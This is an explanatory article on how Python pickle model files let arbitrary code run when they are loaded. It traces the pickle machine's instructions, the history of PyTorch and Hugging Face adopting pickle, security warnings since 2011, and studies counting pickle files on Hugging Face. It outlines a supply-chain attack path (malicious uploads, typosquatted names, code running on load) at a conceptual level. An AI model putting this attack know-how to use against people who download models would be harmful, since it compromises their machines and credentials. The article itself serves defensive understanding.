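# Pickle model files and the security of model-sharing hubs

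## What a pickle file is and why loading one can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. Most machine learning engineers work in Python, and for years pickle was the usual format for sharing trained models. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of those instructions can make the computer that loads the file run code chosen by the file's author. The risk was smaller when people mostly loaded files they had saved themselves. Now anyone can upload a model to a public website for others to download, so a harmful pickle can reach people who have never heard of its author.

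### What a model file holds

Nearly all of a model file consists of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts little by little until the model does its task well. To run the model, a computer also needs its architecture, meaning its layers and the order in which data passes through them. In PyTorch, the main library for building models, the architecture is ordinary Python code. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) uses a small image classifier as an example. Its 62,006 weights are divided into ten blocks, and its architecture is a Python class of fewer than twenty lines.

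A file saved for resuming training, called a checkpoint, must also contain the state of the optimizer (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights), the number of passes made over the training data and the latest error score. A checkpoint is often two to three times larger than the model alone.

Saving a model converts its linked objects in memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Loading the model rebuilds those objects from the bytes, which is called deserialization.

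Training a model from scratch costs a lot, so engineers often start from one that somebody else has trained. They find it on a model hub, a website where people publish and download trained models. Each project published on a hub is a repository, which may hold several files in several formats. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) listed the 15 leading hubs as of July 2024. Hugging Face had 752,269 models, about eighteen times as many as the next hub on the list. A year later, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) put Hugging Face's total above 1.8 million.

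### The pickle machine

A pickle is a program for a very simple machine that exists only as software inside Python. Python's developers describe this machine in the source code of their pickle-inspection module. It keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile where instructions add objects to the top and take them from the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the file may need again. A Python list can contain the same object twice, and the memo keeps it as one object after loading, rather than two copies.

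The machine executes each instruction once, from first to last. It has no loops, no conditions and no arithmetic. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack as the result of loading.

*Never a dill moment*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, traces a harmless pickle from start to finish with Fickling, the firm's tool for examining pickles. The pickle uses fifteen instructions to rebuild the Python list [1, '2', {3: 4}], which contains the number 1, the text "2", and a dictionary (a table that pairs keys with values) that pairs the key 3 with the value 4.

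| Step | Instruction | What it does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PROTO | Gives the version of the pickle format | empty |
| 2 | FRAME | Opens a block of data that the loader may fetch ahead | empty |
| 3 | EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | [] |
| 4 | MEMOIZE | Notes the list in the memo as number 0 | [] |
| 5 | MARK | Adds a marker | [], MARK |
| 6 | BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | [], MARK, 1 |
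| 7 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text '2' | [], MARK, 1, '2' |
| 8 | MEMOIZE | Notes the text as number 1 | [], MARK, 1, '2' |
| 9 | EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | [], MARK, 1, '2', {} |
| 10 | MEMOIZE | Notes the dictionary as number 2 | [], MARK, 1, '2', {} |
| 11 | BININT1 | Adds the number 3 | [], MARK, 1, '2', {}, 3 |
| 12 | BININT1 | Adds the number 4 | [], MARK, 1, '2', {}, 3, 4 |
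| 13 | SETITEM | Takes off 4 and 3 and enters them in the dictionary | [], MARK, 1, '2', {3: 4} |
| 14 | APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list below it | [1, '2', {3: 4}] |
| 15 | STOP | Hands back the top object and ends | empty |

The marker in step 5 lets a single instruction, APPENDS, add any number of items to a list. The machine takes everything above the marker and puts it in the list beneath. No later instruction fetches the three memo entries, so they are useless here. Python's developers say this happens often, because the saving program stores objects in case it needs them again.

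None of the fifteen instructions can do anything except create and arrange Python's own basic objects.

### Importing and calling

Pickle has dedicated instructions for numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. It has none for a PyTorch tensor (the block of numbers in which PyTorch keeps weights) or for any other kind of object that a library or user has defined. The security risk arises because the machine has to use Python code outside the pickle to rebuild these objects, which it does in two steps.

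The first step is to import a callable, a Python function or class that a pickle can name and have run during loading. The GLOBAL instruction includes the name of a module (a file of Python code) and the name of an object inside that module. The machine looks up that object and puts it on the stack. A newer instruction, STACK_GLOBAL, does the same with names already on the stack.

The REDUCE instruction then takes a callable and its arguments off the stack, runs the callable with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack. A few related instructions, which create an object from a class or restore its saved state, can also run code.

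Trail of Bits points out that Python executes a module's code when it imports the module, so a pickle can run code just by importing one, without reaching a REDUCE opcode.

Loading even a legitimate model requires finding classes on the user's machine and running them, because pickle saves functions and classes by name only. When it saves an object, it records the object's data and the name of its class, but not the class's code. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, it does this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class, or add to it, and still load objects saved with the older version. But because the code isn't saved, a PyTorch model saved whole can fail to load after someone moves or renames the code that defines it.

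A class can also define a `__reduce__` method to specify how pickle should rebuild its objects. The method, after which the REDUCE instruction is named, returns a callable and the arguments to give it. The saving program writes both into the pickle file, and the loading program makes the call. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library whose tensor class specifies a function that reads weights from a file, along with the filename. On loading, the function runs, reads the weights and returns a tensor. This is a sensible way to restore an object that would be awkward to describe piece by piece.

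Even a model file that stores only a dictionary of tensors contains instructions to import and call functions. A loader that ignored these instructions would be safe but would fail on nearly every PyTorch model.

### Why the format sets no limit

The two names that follow GLOBAL can be anything. By default, Python imports whatever class or function they identify, and REDUCE calls it with the arguments the file supplies, whether that code assembles tensors or deletes files.

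Two limits in pickle's design offer little protection. First, the machine that runs a pickle's instructions cannot even add two numbers, but it can call Python code, which can use loops, arithmetic, files and the network. Second, a pickle can carry only a function's name, not its code, so an attacker has to choose among callables already on the victim's computer. Python itself, however, includes functions that pass commands to the operating system and functions that execute any text as Python code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a guide for users of the hub, names these built-in functions as one reason pickle is dangerous.

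Up to version 2.2, Python's pickle loader refused to call a function unless a programmer had registered or flagged it as safe. Version 2.3, released in 2003, dropped this partial check. In their comments, the developers called this "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. They wrote that nobody had done a security analysis good enough to guarantee safety, and that no use of pickle justified doing one. That judgment probably seemed reasonable because programs mostly used pickle to store their own data.

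The current documentation opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." It tells readers never to load a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with. It suggests signing data so that the recipient can detect changes, and using a simpler format such as JSON for untrusted data. A signature shows only who signed the file and whether it has changed since, so it is little help to someone who has no reason to trust the signer.

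Programmers can limit which callables a pickle file uses by opening it with a restricted loader, which accepts only those on an approved list. Deciding what to put on the list is hard. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *DITTO* that the same callable can rebuild a legitimate object in one file and carry out an attack in another, and that some harmless image-recognition models rely on callables that an attacker could also use.

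### Pickles inside other files

Few model files on a hub have "pickle" in their names. PyTorch's saving function uses pickle by default, but people usually give the file the extension .pt or .pth. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017), these files have been uncompressed ZIP archives since version 1.6. In each archive, the entry data.pkl is a pickle of the saved object without its raw numbers, which are stored in a folder named data, one file for each block. Two small entries record the version and the byte order (the order in which the saving computer arranges the bytes of a number).

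Most of the archive is therefore harmless data, and the pickle may be only a tiny fraction of it. But the loader has to execute the pickle to determine which numbers belong where, so what happens on loading depends on the pickle's contents. Qin and colleagues divide loading into three stages: the library locates the pickle inside the file, the pickle machine executes it, and the resulting objects form the model. They count any model file as pickle-based if loading it requires running at least one pickle, whatever its extension or packaging. This definition is useful because the danger comes from running the pickle.

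Several other Python tools build on pickle and inherit the problem. People who use scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models, often save their work with joblib, which handles large blocks of numbers efficiently by letting several processes share one copy. Joblib's developers write in *Serialization and memory-mapped loading* that loading a file from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted code. They never meant joblib for exchanging models between strangers, and they do not accept security reports that begin with a malicious joblib file, on the grounds that the user should not have loaded it. Debian's copy of the scikit-learn manual contains the same warning about untrusted files for every saving method that uses pickle. Two more tools, dill and cloudpickle, extend pickle to objects it cannot save, such as functions defined on the spot. Zhao and colleagues list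 joblib, dill and cloudpickle, along with pickle, as open to code injection.

### Formats that hold data and formats that hold instructions

Pickle and its relatives are instruction formats, meaning that a file contains instructions for the loader to carry out. A file in a data format contains only values, arranged in a structure that the loader's programmers fixed beforehand. For example, a file in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, can contain text, numbers, lists and tables, but it cannot instruct the loader to call a function. According to the Python documentation, loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. Among model formats, safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only numbers and their description. GGUF, a 2023 format for running language models on local machines, also has a fixed layout.

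Instruction formats such as pickle have lasted because they are more flexible than data formats. *Model persistence*, scikit-learn's comparison of ways to save a model, lists the ability to save most Python objects as an advantage of pickle. Skops, a safer alternative, supports fewer types and is slower. The comparison rates ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, as the most secure option, but ONNX does not support every scikit-learn model, and the user cannot get the original Python object back. If a format stores only weights, the architecture has to come from elsewhere, usually a library the user has already installed.

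The division between the two groups is also not clear-cut. Zhao and colleagues rate ONNX as secure and report no known way to inject code through it. Kellas and colleagues list it among formats that permit operations an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though they know of no real attack. Zhao and colleagues also rate as secure the file format of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, but Qin and colleagues had to test NumPy files to learn whether loading them required pickle. The risk in each case depends on how much a file can make the loading program do, which is a great deal for pickle and very little for a file that holds only weights.

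### From upload to running code

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they obtain from someone else. Here the component is a model, while in ordinary software it might be a code library.

An attacker opens an account on a hub and publishes a repository containing a pickle-based file. Zhao and colleagues assume that people generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors, and often put convenience ahead of checking. The attacker can gain more trust by obtaining a leaked access key to a respected account, or by registering a name that a known organisation has given up. Kellas and colleagues add the old trick of choosing a name one typo away from a popular one.

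An engineer then finds the model and downloads it. The pickle does nothing while it sits on disk, and a scanner can list its instructions without executing them. The engineer then loads the model, typically with a line or two of code copied from the repository's description. Some libraries download and load the model in a single call, which leaves no natural point at which to inspect the file.

When the pickle machine reaches the attacker's import and call during loading, Python runs them with the permissions of the person who started the program. The attacker's code can read that person's files, including saved passwords and access keys, and connect to other computers. The loaded model may still work exactly as described, so testing its answers would not reveal the attack, and the code will have run before any testing begins.

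## PyTorch and how pickle became the usual format

Pickle gradually became the usual format for models. By about 2014 the scikit-learn project was teaching its users to save trained models with it. PyTorch's developers built their own saving function on pickle in 2016, and from late 2018 Hugging Face distributed language models in files saved with this function. The developers had sensible reasons each time, but they also had public warnings from security researchers, who had been demonstrating attacks on pickle since at least 2011.

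### Pickle and joblib in scikit-learn

A trained scikit-learn model is an ordinary Python object, so pickle, Python's built-in tool for saving objects, works on it with no extra programming. Around 2014 Raul Garreta wrote a page for the project's manual showing how to do this (*added a new section on model persistence*). The example trains a classifier on a small table of iris measurements, saves it as a pickle with one line of code, restores it with another, and uses the restored model to classify a flower. For larger models Garreta suggested joblib, which handles large amounts of data more efficiently.

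Garreta's page repeats Python's warning about untrusted data and explains the reason for it. For more detail, it refers readers to Alex Gaynor's 2014 conference talk, *Pickles are for Delis, not Software*, on the "serious repercussions" of pickle for an application's security and maintenance.

Garreta also worried that a model saved under one version of scikit-learn might not load under the next. The page advises readers to record their library versions and keep a snapshot of the training data, so that they can retrain the model if the file stops working. This is good advice for people who load their own models, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a model and never had the data.

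### torch.save and torch.load

PyTorch is the Python successor to Torch, a library for the Lua programming language. PyTorch's tensors worked with pickle from the first test version, but not well. In notes posted on 1 September 2016, on the same page as PyTorch's *alpha-2 Release*, the developers said that pickle had to copy all the data before writing it and did not preserve data sharing between tensors. They had therefore written torch.save and torch.load, which people could use in the same way as pickle's functions.

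An example in PyTorch's manual shows why tensors that share stored values should still share them after being saved and loaded. One tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9, and a second uses the same stored values for the even numbers. Someone saves the pair, loads it again and doubles the second tensor. The first tensor then reads 1, 4, 3, 8, 5, 12, 7, 16, 9. If the file had held two separate copies, the first tensor would not have changed. A network that uses the same weights in two places would stop working properly if they were loaded as separate copies.

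PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization*, from version 0.3.0, shows how the developers solved both problems. torch.save still uses pickle to save the object, but it replaces each block of stored numbers with a short record of the block's type, size and identifying key. A file from this version consists of five pickles followed by the numbers themselves, which are not pickled. The first three pickles hold an identifying number, the format version and some facts about the computer that saved the file. The fourth holds the object, and the fifth lists the keys.

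The developers changed how pickle handled large blocks of numbers but did not change its ability to import and call functions. Their description of torch.load in that version covers moving tensors between processors in detail but contains no security warning. To guard against accidents, torch.save stored a copy of the model class's source code in the file, and torch.load warned the user if it differed from the copy on their machine.

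Trail of Bits gives several reasons why people still use pickle: it is built into Python, it is easy to use, it can save custom Python objects, and it lets people stop training and resume later. Being able to resume matters a great deal when training takes days and the hardware can fail. One call to torch.save can store a whole checkpoint, whatever types of object it contains.

PyTorch's design gave its developers another reason to use pickle. "Your model is defined by your code," they wrote in the 2016 notes, so a researcher could send data down a different path through the network by adding an *if* statement. Such a model is hard to describe as a fixed table of layers. Pickle doesn't need one because it refers to the model's class by name. In a later version of the manual, the developers called torch.save "especially useful for prototyping, researching, and training". They offered a different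 function for models that had to run without Python.

### Saving the whole model or only its weights

PyTorch's note on saving, which PyTorch dates to 26 February 2017, covers two ways of using torch.save.

A researcher can save the whole model object or only its state dictionary, a table that pairs the name of each block of weights with its tensor. A pickle of the whole object names the model's class and every class of layer inside it, and loading it takes one line of code. To use a state dictionary, someone must create an empty model from the original code and then copy the numbers into it. In an example from PyTorch's manual, the dictionary for a two-layer network holds 13 numbers in four entries, a block of weights and a block of biases (numbers that the layer adds to its result) for each layer.

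PyTorch's developers recommended saving a model's parameters as a dictionary for convenience, not safety, because a model saved whole breaks too easily when its code changes. In *How to save/load Torch models?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, one user added that a dictionary is easier to edit and to load into other models, and that some complicated models cannot be pickled whole. The user considered the choice otherwise "a matter of taste."

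The dictionary holds only names and numbers, so it could have been safe to share, but torch.save put it through pickle like everything else. Loading was the more serious problem. torch.load would rebuild whatever the file described, even when the user expected only weights. The recommended code calls torch.load first, then passes the result to a second function that copies the weights into the model. Any code in the file would therefore run before the second function could check the dictionary. Following the recommendation made people's own files less likely to break, but it didn't protect them from files made by others.

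### Why researchers accepted what engineers avoided

In many years as a software engineer outside machine learning, Nelson Elhage believed that pickle had practically no valid uses. *What's with ML software and pickles?* (2023), an essay on the blog Made of Bugs, explains why Elhage came to see pickle differently after taking a job in machine learning.

Pickle became the usual format partly because researchers are trying to produce knowledge rather than software. They try many ideas and expect most to fail. They throw away most of their code and often rewrite even the successful parts for the next project. Usually the same few people write the code and load the files, so an attack is unlikely. If a code change stops a file from loading, it doesn't matter much when nobody was going to open that file again. Designing a file format would also take time away from the experiment.

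Elhage imagines a researcher testing variations on a new kind of network. She has to send each variation to a cluster of machines, save snapshots in case a machine fails, and load the trained models afterwards to compare them. If she designed a format with an entry for every setting, she would have to extend it each time she had a new idea. Pickle saves the model as it stands, including any unusual component she has just written. If the project goes well, she may tidy up and save only the settings and a function that builds the model from them. But some of the settings are themselves Python functions, such as the one the network applies to its numbers between layers. Pickle can store these by name, so she keeps using it.

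Elhage considers all this "basically fine", if somewhat distasteful and risky, as long as the files stay inside a trusted team. But people get used to pickle and keep using it where it fits badly, and the habit spreads into the tools. Elhage's main example is PyTorch, whose files mostly have to store only lists and dictionaries of text and tensors.

There is decent evidence that researchers had real needs. In *Advanced Pickle Security*, a 2018 conference talk, lvh had already said that many scientific users of pickle "have pretty good reasons to use it", and that simply telling them to stop is therefore not very helpful. Some evidence also counts against the rival explanation, that people didn't know about the danger. Garreta explained the risk to scikit-learn's users in plain terms and recommended pickle on the same page. Programmers at Inria, the French computing research institute, also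 accepted the risk in a library that passes PyTorch models between machines. In *Find a safe way to share a Torch Module*, they called torch.save and torch.load "harshly unsafe" but reported that they had found no satisfactory alternative. They kept the functions and had the library print a warning. But these people wrote libraries and manuals, and Trail of Bits thinks that many ordinary users, who may have no background in computer science, do not understand the danger of a model file from an unknown source.

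Elhage raises the hardest case for this explanation, Google's researchers. They had the same need to try things quickly, yet the tools around TensorFlow and JAX, Google's libraries for building models, have mostly used Protocol Buffers (a data format with a layout fixed in advance) and NumPy files. So research of this kind can get by without much pickle. Elhage answers that researchers generally found PyTorch easier to learn and modify, and that this is probably why it became dominant. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that pickle helped make PyTorch easy. Pickle probably did help with saving whole models, but its benefit is much less clear for a dictionary of weights, which a researcher could have saved with one line of code in either case. Researchers used pickle for weights out of habit and because torch.save was already there.

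### pytorch_model.bin and publication to strangers

PyTorch's team was among the first to publish weights for others to use. In about 2017, it added well-known image-recognition networks with downloadable trained weights to its vision library, according to PyTorch's *Add models and modelzoo, some bugfixes*. Anyone who used these files was already trusting the same team by running its library.

Hugging Face released the first version of its pytorch_pretrained_bert library on 17 November 2018. Google had published its language model BERT as a TensorFlow checkpoint, and the library included a tool for converting such checkpoints into PyTorch files. According to the library's PyPI page, *pytorch pretrained bert*, the company did the same with OpenAI's GPT-2. Two of the best-known language models of the time were therefore released in a format not based on pickle, but reached PyTorch users as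 pickles.

The converted file was named pytorch_model.bin. Hugging Face's *Loading Google AI or OpenAI pre-trained weights or PyTorch dump* describes a model as an archive or folder with two files. One is a JSON configuration file with settings such as the number of layers. The other is pytorch_model.bin, which it calls a PyTorch dump "saved with the usual `torch.save()`". The .bin extension means "binary" and doesn't indicate that the file uses pickle. The library supplied the model's code and the JSON file supplied the settings, so pytorch_model.bin only had to supply the weights, the part of the model with the least need for a format that can call functions.

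Other people could soon publish in the same way. From December 2018 the library could load versions of a model that its users had trained further, and the release of 25 April 2019, *Better model/tokenizer serialization, relax network connection requirements, new scripts and bug fixes*, included advice on how to save them. PyTorch 1.0, also from late 2018, introduced Torch Hub, which let people put a model's code and weights in a project on GitHub, the code-sharing website, for others to load with a single call (PyTorch, *JIT Compiler, Faster Distributed, C++ Frontend*). Hugging Face's own hub has models that go back to 2019, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025).

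The files were the same kind that researchers had been keeping on their own disks, but the reasons for not worrying about them no longer held. Elhage's researcher was safe mainly because she had made the file herself. Someone who downloads a model from a hub usually knows its author only as an account name and has little to check the model against. Trail of Bits points out that organisations were happy to publish trained models partly because they could keep their training data and methods private.

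Downloading also became automatic. An engineer can review a third-party model's code and pin the program to the version they approved. Elhage notes that this often does not cover the pickle, because the program downloads it from the internet when it runs. Whoever controls the file can then put new code into an already reviewed system. Hugging Face's early library normally checked the server for changes to a model's file before using the copy on disk. From the April 2019 release, it could use that copy when it could not reach the server.

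A harmful pickle can also harm someone other than the person who chose the model. Trail of Bits gave the example of Microsoft's Azure ML, which ran customers' models on Microsoft's computers. A customer could upload a harmful pickle to attack the service or, if Microsoft had not separated its customers' jobs well enough, to steal other customers' models.

### The warnings of 2011 and 2021

Marco Slaviero of the security firm SensePost gave a talk on pickle at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 4 August 2011. The abstract of the talk, *Sour Pickles*, treats pickle's ability to run code as already known. Slaviero thought the field lacked a public guide to exploiting it, because the published attacks were "toy examples only". He surveyed public Python code to find out how common the weakness was and released tools for building attacks. According to SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation*,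 the demonstrations targeted a library, a piece of security software, typical web applications, peer-to-peer software and a version of Linux.

The list does not include machine learning. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) dates the knowledge that pickle is insecure from this talk, and notes that PyTorch still used it. That date is rather late, since Python's developers had given up on making pickle safe by 2003. But the talk showed working attacks on real programs five years before PyTorch's developers wrote torch.save, so they could have known about it. Then again, Slaviero's targets were mostly programs that accepted data from outsiders, and in 2016 researchers usually made model files for their own use.

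By early 2021 that had changed, and complaints were reaching PyTorch directly. The technology news site *The Register* reported one in *Trail of Bits security peeps emit tool to weaponize Python's insecure pickle*. A developer with the username KOLANICH had opened an issue on PyTorch's GitHub page, saying that pickle could hide backdoors and that many projects still used torch.save and torch.load. Other developers replied that there was already a warning and discussed what else to do. PyTorch had evidently added that warning after version 0.3.0.

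Trail of Bits reported its concerns about shared models to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub on 25 January 2021. According to its published account, the maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding more warnings. They checked models on PyTorch Hub for quality and usefulness, but did not vet their publishers or audit the code closely before linking to it. They said users were responsible for making sure that a third party's model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits had recommended a safer format, and concluded that the maintainers did not seem to be adopting one.

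Trail of Bits answered that this was not enough. Attackers were increasingly using misspelt names to spread harmful software packages, and they could do the same with models. They could also add harmful code to a legitimate model while its published source code stayed harmless. A user who read all of the source would find nothing wrong, and would have to examine the model file itself with a tool such as Fickling. The firm called abandoning pickle "relatively straightforward for most frameworks" and "an easy win for security".

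The maintainers' position had some merit for PyTorch Hub, where a model came with its own Python code that ran on the user's computer. A safe format for the weights would have removed the better-hidden danger, code inside the pickle file, but a user who loaded a stranger's model would still have been running the stranger's Python code. The argument is much weaker for a file like pytorch_model.bin, where the user already had the code from a library and the stranger supplied little more than numbers.

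Trail of Bits also made the change sound easier than it was. It suggested saving the dictionary of weights as JSON, which stores numbers as text. A weight usually takes four bytes in a PyTorch file but about nine digits to write out exactly, so the JSON file would be roughly three times as large. For the medium version of GPT-2, which has 345 million weights, the file would be about 4 gigabytes instead of 1.4. The firm mentioned more compact formats too, but any replacement would have had to coexist with existing pickle files, and PyTorch's developers had told users they could save almost anything.

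On the main question, though, Trail of Bits had the better argument. Users cannot reasonably judge whether a file is trustworthy if opening it the normal way exposes them to attack. Most of them had never heard of Fickling. The maintainers could have offered a loader that accepted only weights without making anyone give up pickle.

PyTorch's developers added at least one more warning in June 2021, when *Add pickle security warning to package docs* put a notice about pickle in the manual for torch.package, PyTorch's tool for bundling a model with its code. A loader restricted to weights came later, first as an option and eventually as the default. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* describes it as a partial answer to an issue on the project's GitHub page. The advice to users has stayed much the same. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a 2025 thread on PyTorch's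 developer forum, someone asked how to fix a weakness in an old version of the loader. The reply was that it mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!"

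## Four counts of pickle models on Hugging Face, 2024 to 2026

Four research groups have counted pickle models on Hugging Face since early 2024. Their headline figures, in date order, are 59%, 55%, 44.9% and 9.3%. The groups counted different things, and the 59% includes several formats that are not pickle, so the figures do not establish a steep decline.

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, counted individual files in popular repositories. Zhao and colleagues surveyed nearly the whole hub and counted how often each format appeared. Kellas and colleagues counted the popular repositories that contained a pickle, and Qin and colleagues did the same for popular repositories no more than a year old.

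| Study | Date of the data | Repositories covered | The percentage is a share of | How the researchers recognised a format | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 18 March 2024 | The 4,023 most downloaded | Model files | Extension, then the file's bytes | 59% "unsafe" |
| Zhao and colleagues | 12 July 2024 | 705,991, nearly the whole hub | Occurrences of a format | Extension | 55% pickle-based |
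| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | 16,661 with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | Repositories | Extension | 44.9% contain a pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 new ones with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | Repositories | Extension, then a scan result or a test | 9.3% contain a pickle |

### Why researchers study Hugging Face

All four groups chose Hugging Face, mainly because most public models are there. The 15 hubs that Zhao and colleagues listed in July 2024 had 841,798 models in total, 89% of them on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives newer totals for five hubs: 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope (two Chinese hubs), 26 on PyTorch Hub, and 16 on OpenMMLab, a collection of image-recognition tools. Hugging Face's share was again 89%. By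 April 2026, Hugging Face had 2.7 million models, according to *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026).

OpenCSG, the second-largest hub, had only 26,187 models on the 2024 list and probably adds less than its size suggests. Siddiq and colleagues attribute a burst of new repositories there in August 2024 to a feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk.

Even these totals depend on whether the unit is a model or a repository. OpenMMLab has 2,404 models on one list and 16 repositories on the other, presumably because each of its repositories offers many models.

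Hugging Face is also easy to study. Its programming interface gives researchers every public repository's file list and monthly downloads (those over the past 30 days). Other hubs can be harder to survey. Siddiq and colleagues began with the same 15 hubs and kept only the five that met their conditions, which included being able to retrieve details of every repository and load the models with standard tools. Kellas and colleagues chose Hugging Face partly because people had already reported malicious pickles there. None of the four counts covers pickle's share on other hubs.

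### One hub, several shares

Imagine a hub with ten repositories. Three are old, and people published the other seven within the past year.

| Repository | Age | Model files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1 pickle of weights |
| 2 | Old | 1 pickle of weights |
| 3 | Old | 1 pickle of weights, 1 safetensors file with the same weights |
| 4 | New | 2 safetensors files of weights, 1 small pickle of training settings |
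| 5 | New | 5 safetensors files, which together hold one large model |
| 6 | New | 1 safetensors file |
| 7 | New | 1 safetensors file |
| 8 | New | 4 GGUF files |
| 9 | New | 1 ONNX file, 1 NumPy file |
| 10 | New | None, only a description |

The hub has 20 model files, and four of them are pickles. Pickle's share of this hub can be anything from 14% to 44%:

| What someone counts | Result | Share |
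|---|---|---|
| Files that are pickles | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Occurrences of a format that are pickle | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Repositories that contain a pickle | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Non-empty repositories that contain a pickle | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Repositories whose model files are all pickles | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| New repositories that contain a pickle | 1 of 7 | 14% |

In the second line, each format counts once per repository, no matter how many files use it. Safetensors occurs in five repositories, pickle in four, and GGUF, ONNX and NumPy in one each, for a total of twelve occurrences.

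A share of files depends on how many files people split their models into. If the owner of repository 5 had split the model into 15 files instead of five, pickle's share of files would have dropped from 20% to 13%, even though the hub would contain the same pickles.

Someone who wants the model in repository 4 can load the safetensors files without opening the small pickle, so the danger is much lower than in repository 1. But opening the pickle to check the training settings could still run code. A count of repositories that contain a pickle includes repositories 1 and 4 without distinguishing them. A count of pickle-only repositories leaves out repository 4, but it also leaves out repository 3, where someone with an older program may well load the pickle. None of the four headline figures separates pickles of weights from pickles of settings.

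Measuring storage gives a different figure. Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*, downloaded 8,238 Hugging Face repositories as of 20 October 2022, about a month after the first release of safetensors. Files with the extension .bin, such as pytorch_model.bin, made up 16.5% of the 75,871 files but 71.9% of the 13.2 terabytes. The much smaller JSON files made up 42.5% of the files.

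### Files in the most downloaded repositories

Casey and colleagues ranked 555,755 repositories by monthly downloads and examined the top 4,023. They say a sample of this size gives 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error. Those figures would apply to a random sample, but these were the most downloaded repositories, so the results may not hold for the rest of the hub.

They picked out likely model files by extension, then read the bytes inside to identify the format, which can work even when the extension is misleading. Most formats have recognisable contents. A NumPy file starts with a fixed label, and a safetensors file starts with a number, followed by a block of JSON text of exactly that length. They classed a ZIP archive as an ordinary PyTorch file if it had no sign of NumPy or of TorchScript (PyTorch's format for models that must run without Python).

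They found 22,834 model files, nearly six per repository, and called all of them unsafe except the 9,368 safetensors files. The remaining 13,466, or 59%, were 8,058 PyTorch files, 2,357 NumPy files, 1,919 ONNX files, 581 files in HDF5 (a format common among Keras library users), 539 plain pickles, 7 joblib files and 5 TorchScript files.

The total includes 8,604 pickle files, or about 38%, counting PyTorch, plain pickle and joblib files together. Some of the 539 plain pickles may be PyTorch models, since older PyTorch files begin like any other pickle, but this doesn't change the combined count.

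The word "unsafe" covers very different risks here. NumPy files need pickle only in some cases. For ONNX, the researchers' test attack put code in the file's metadata, and the victim had to extract and run it. They admit that this is less subtle and that an attacker would have to persuade the victim that the step was necessary. Almost any format that can store text would fail such a test, including safetensors, which can hold metadata in its header. HDF5 is a more serious case because a Keras model can contain a layer with custom code, but it isn't pickle either.

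Even 38% is probably a little high for model files in general. The researchers did not search for the .gguf extension, so their total leaves out GGUF files, which people had been publishing since August 2023.

### Formats across nearly the whole hub

Zhao and colleagues collected details of 760,999 models and examined 705,991 of them, leaving out those with restricted access. They report 335,893 instances of PyTorch files, or 51.0%, and 26,696 instances of other pickle files, or 4.1%. They conclude that over 55% of the models use pickle.

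These percentages are not shares of the repositories. The published share for 335,893 is 51.0%, but that number is 47.6% of all 705,991 repositories, or 58.6% if the 133,058 that were empty apart from a description and a small settings file are excluded. The published percentages fit only a total of about 658,600. Zhao and colleagues mention that one repository may contain several formats, so this total is most likely the number of occurrences of a format, as in the 4-of-12 line for the invented hub. It is unlikely to be a number of files, because it amounts to only 1.15 per non-empty repository, whereas Casey and colleagues found nearly six files in each of theirs.

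If this reading is right, between 335,893 and 362,589 repositories in the same data contained a pickle-based file. The higher figure applies if no repository had both a PyTorch file and another kind of pickle. The range is 48% to 51% of all repositories, or 59% to 63% of non-empty ones, so the published 55% understates the share of non-empty repositories with a pickle.

Zhao and colleagues classified files by extension alone, which introduces some error in both directions. They counted every .bin file as PyTorch, whatever it contained. But they put .ckpt under TensorFlow, while Qin and colleagues list it among PyTorch's extensions. The TensorFlow group was only 2.5% of the total, so moving all of it to PyTorch would not change much.

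A bigger limitation is that a survey of the whole hub gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of companies use.

### Popular repositories in March 2025

Kellas and colleagues dealt with this by including only repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, as a rough measure of real-world impact. In March 2025 there were 16,661 such repositories, and 44.9% of them, about 7,480, contained a pickle. The researchers checked the latest version of each repository and counted a file as a pickle if it had one of seven extensions: .pkl, .pickle, .joblib, .dill, .pt, .pth or .bin. They acknowledge that a file's extension suggests its contents but does not prove them. A repository like number 4 on the invented hub would count towards the 44.9% if its settings file had one of the seven extensions.

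Their figures for pickle-only repositories don't agree. They write that 21% of models were still exclusively in the pickle format, which would be about 3,500 of the 16,661 repositories. But they later drew a sample from 4,553 pickle-only repositories, or 27%, to test PyTorch's restricted loader.

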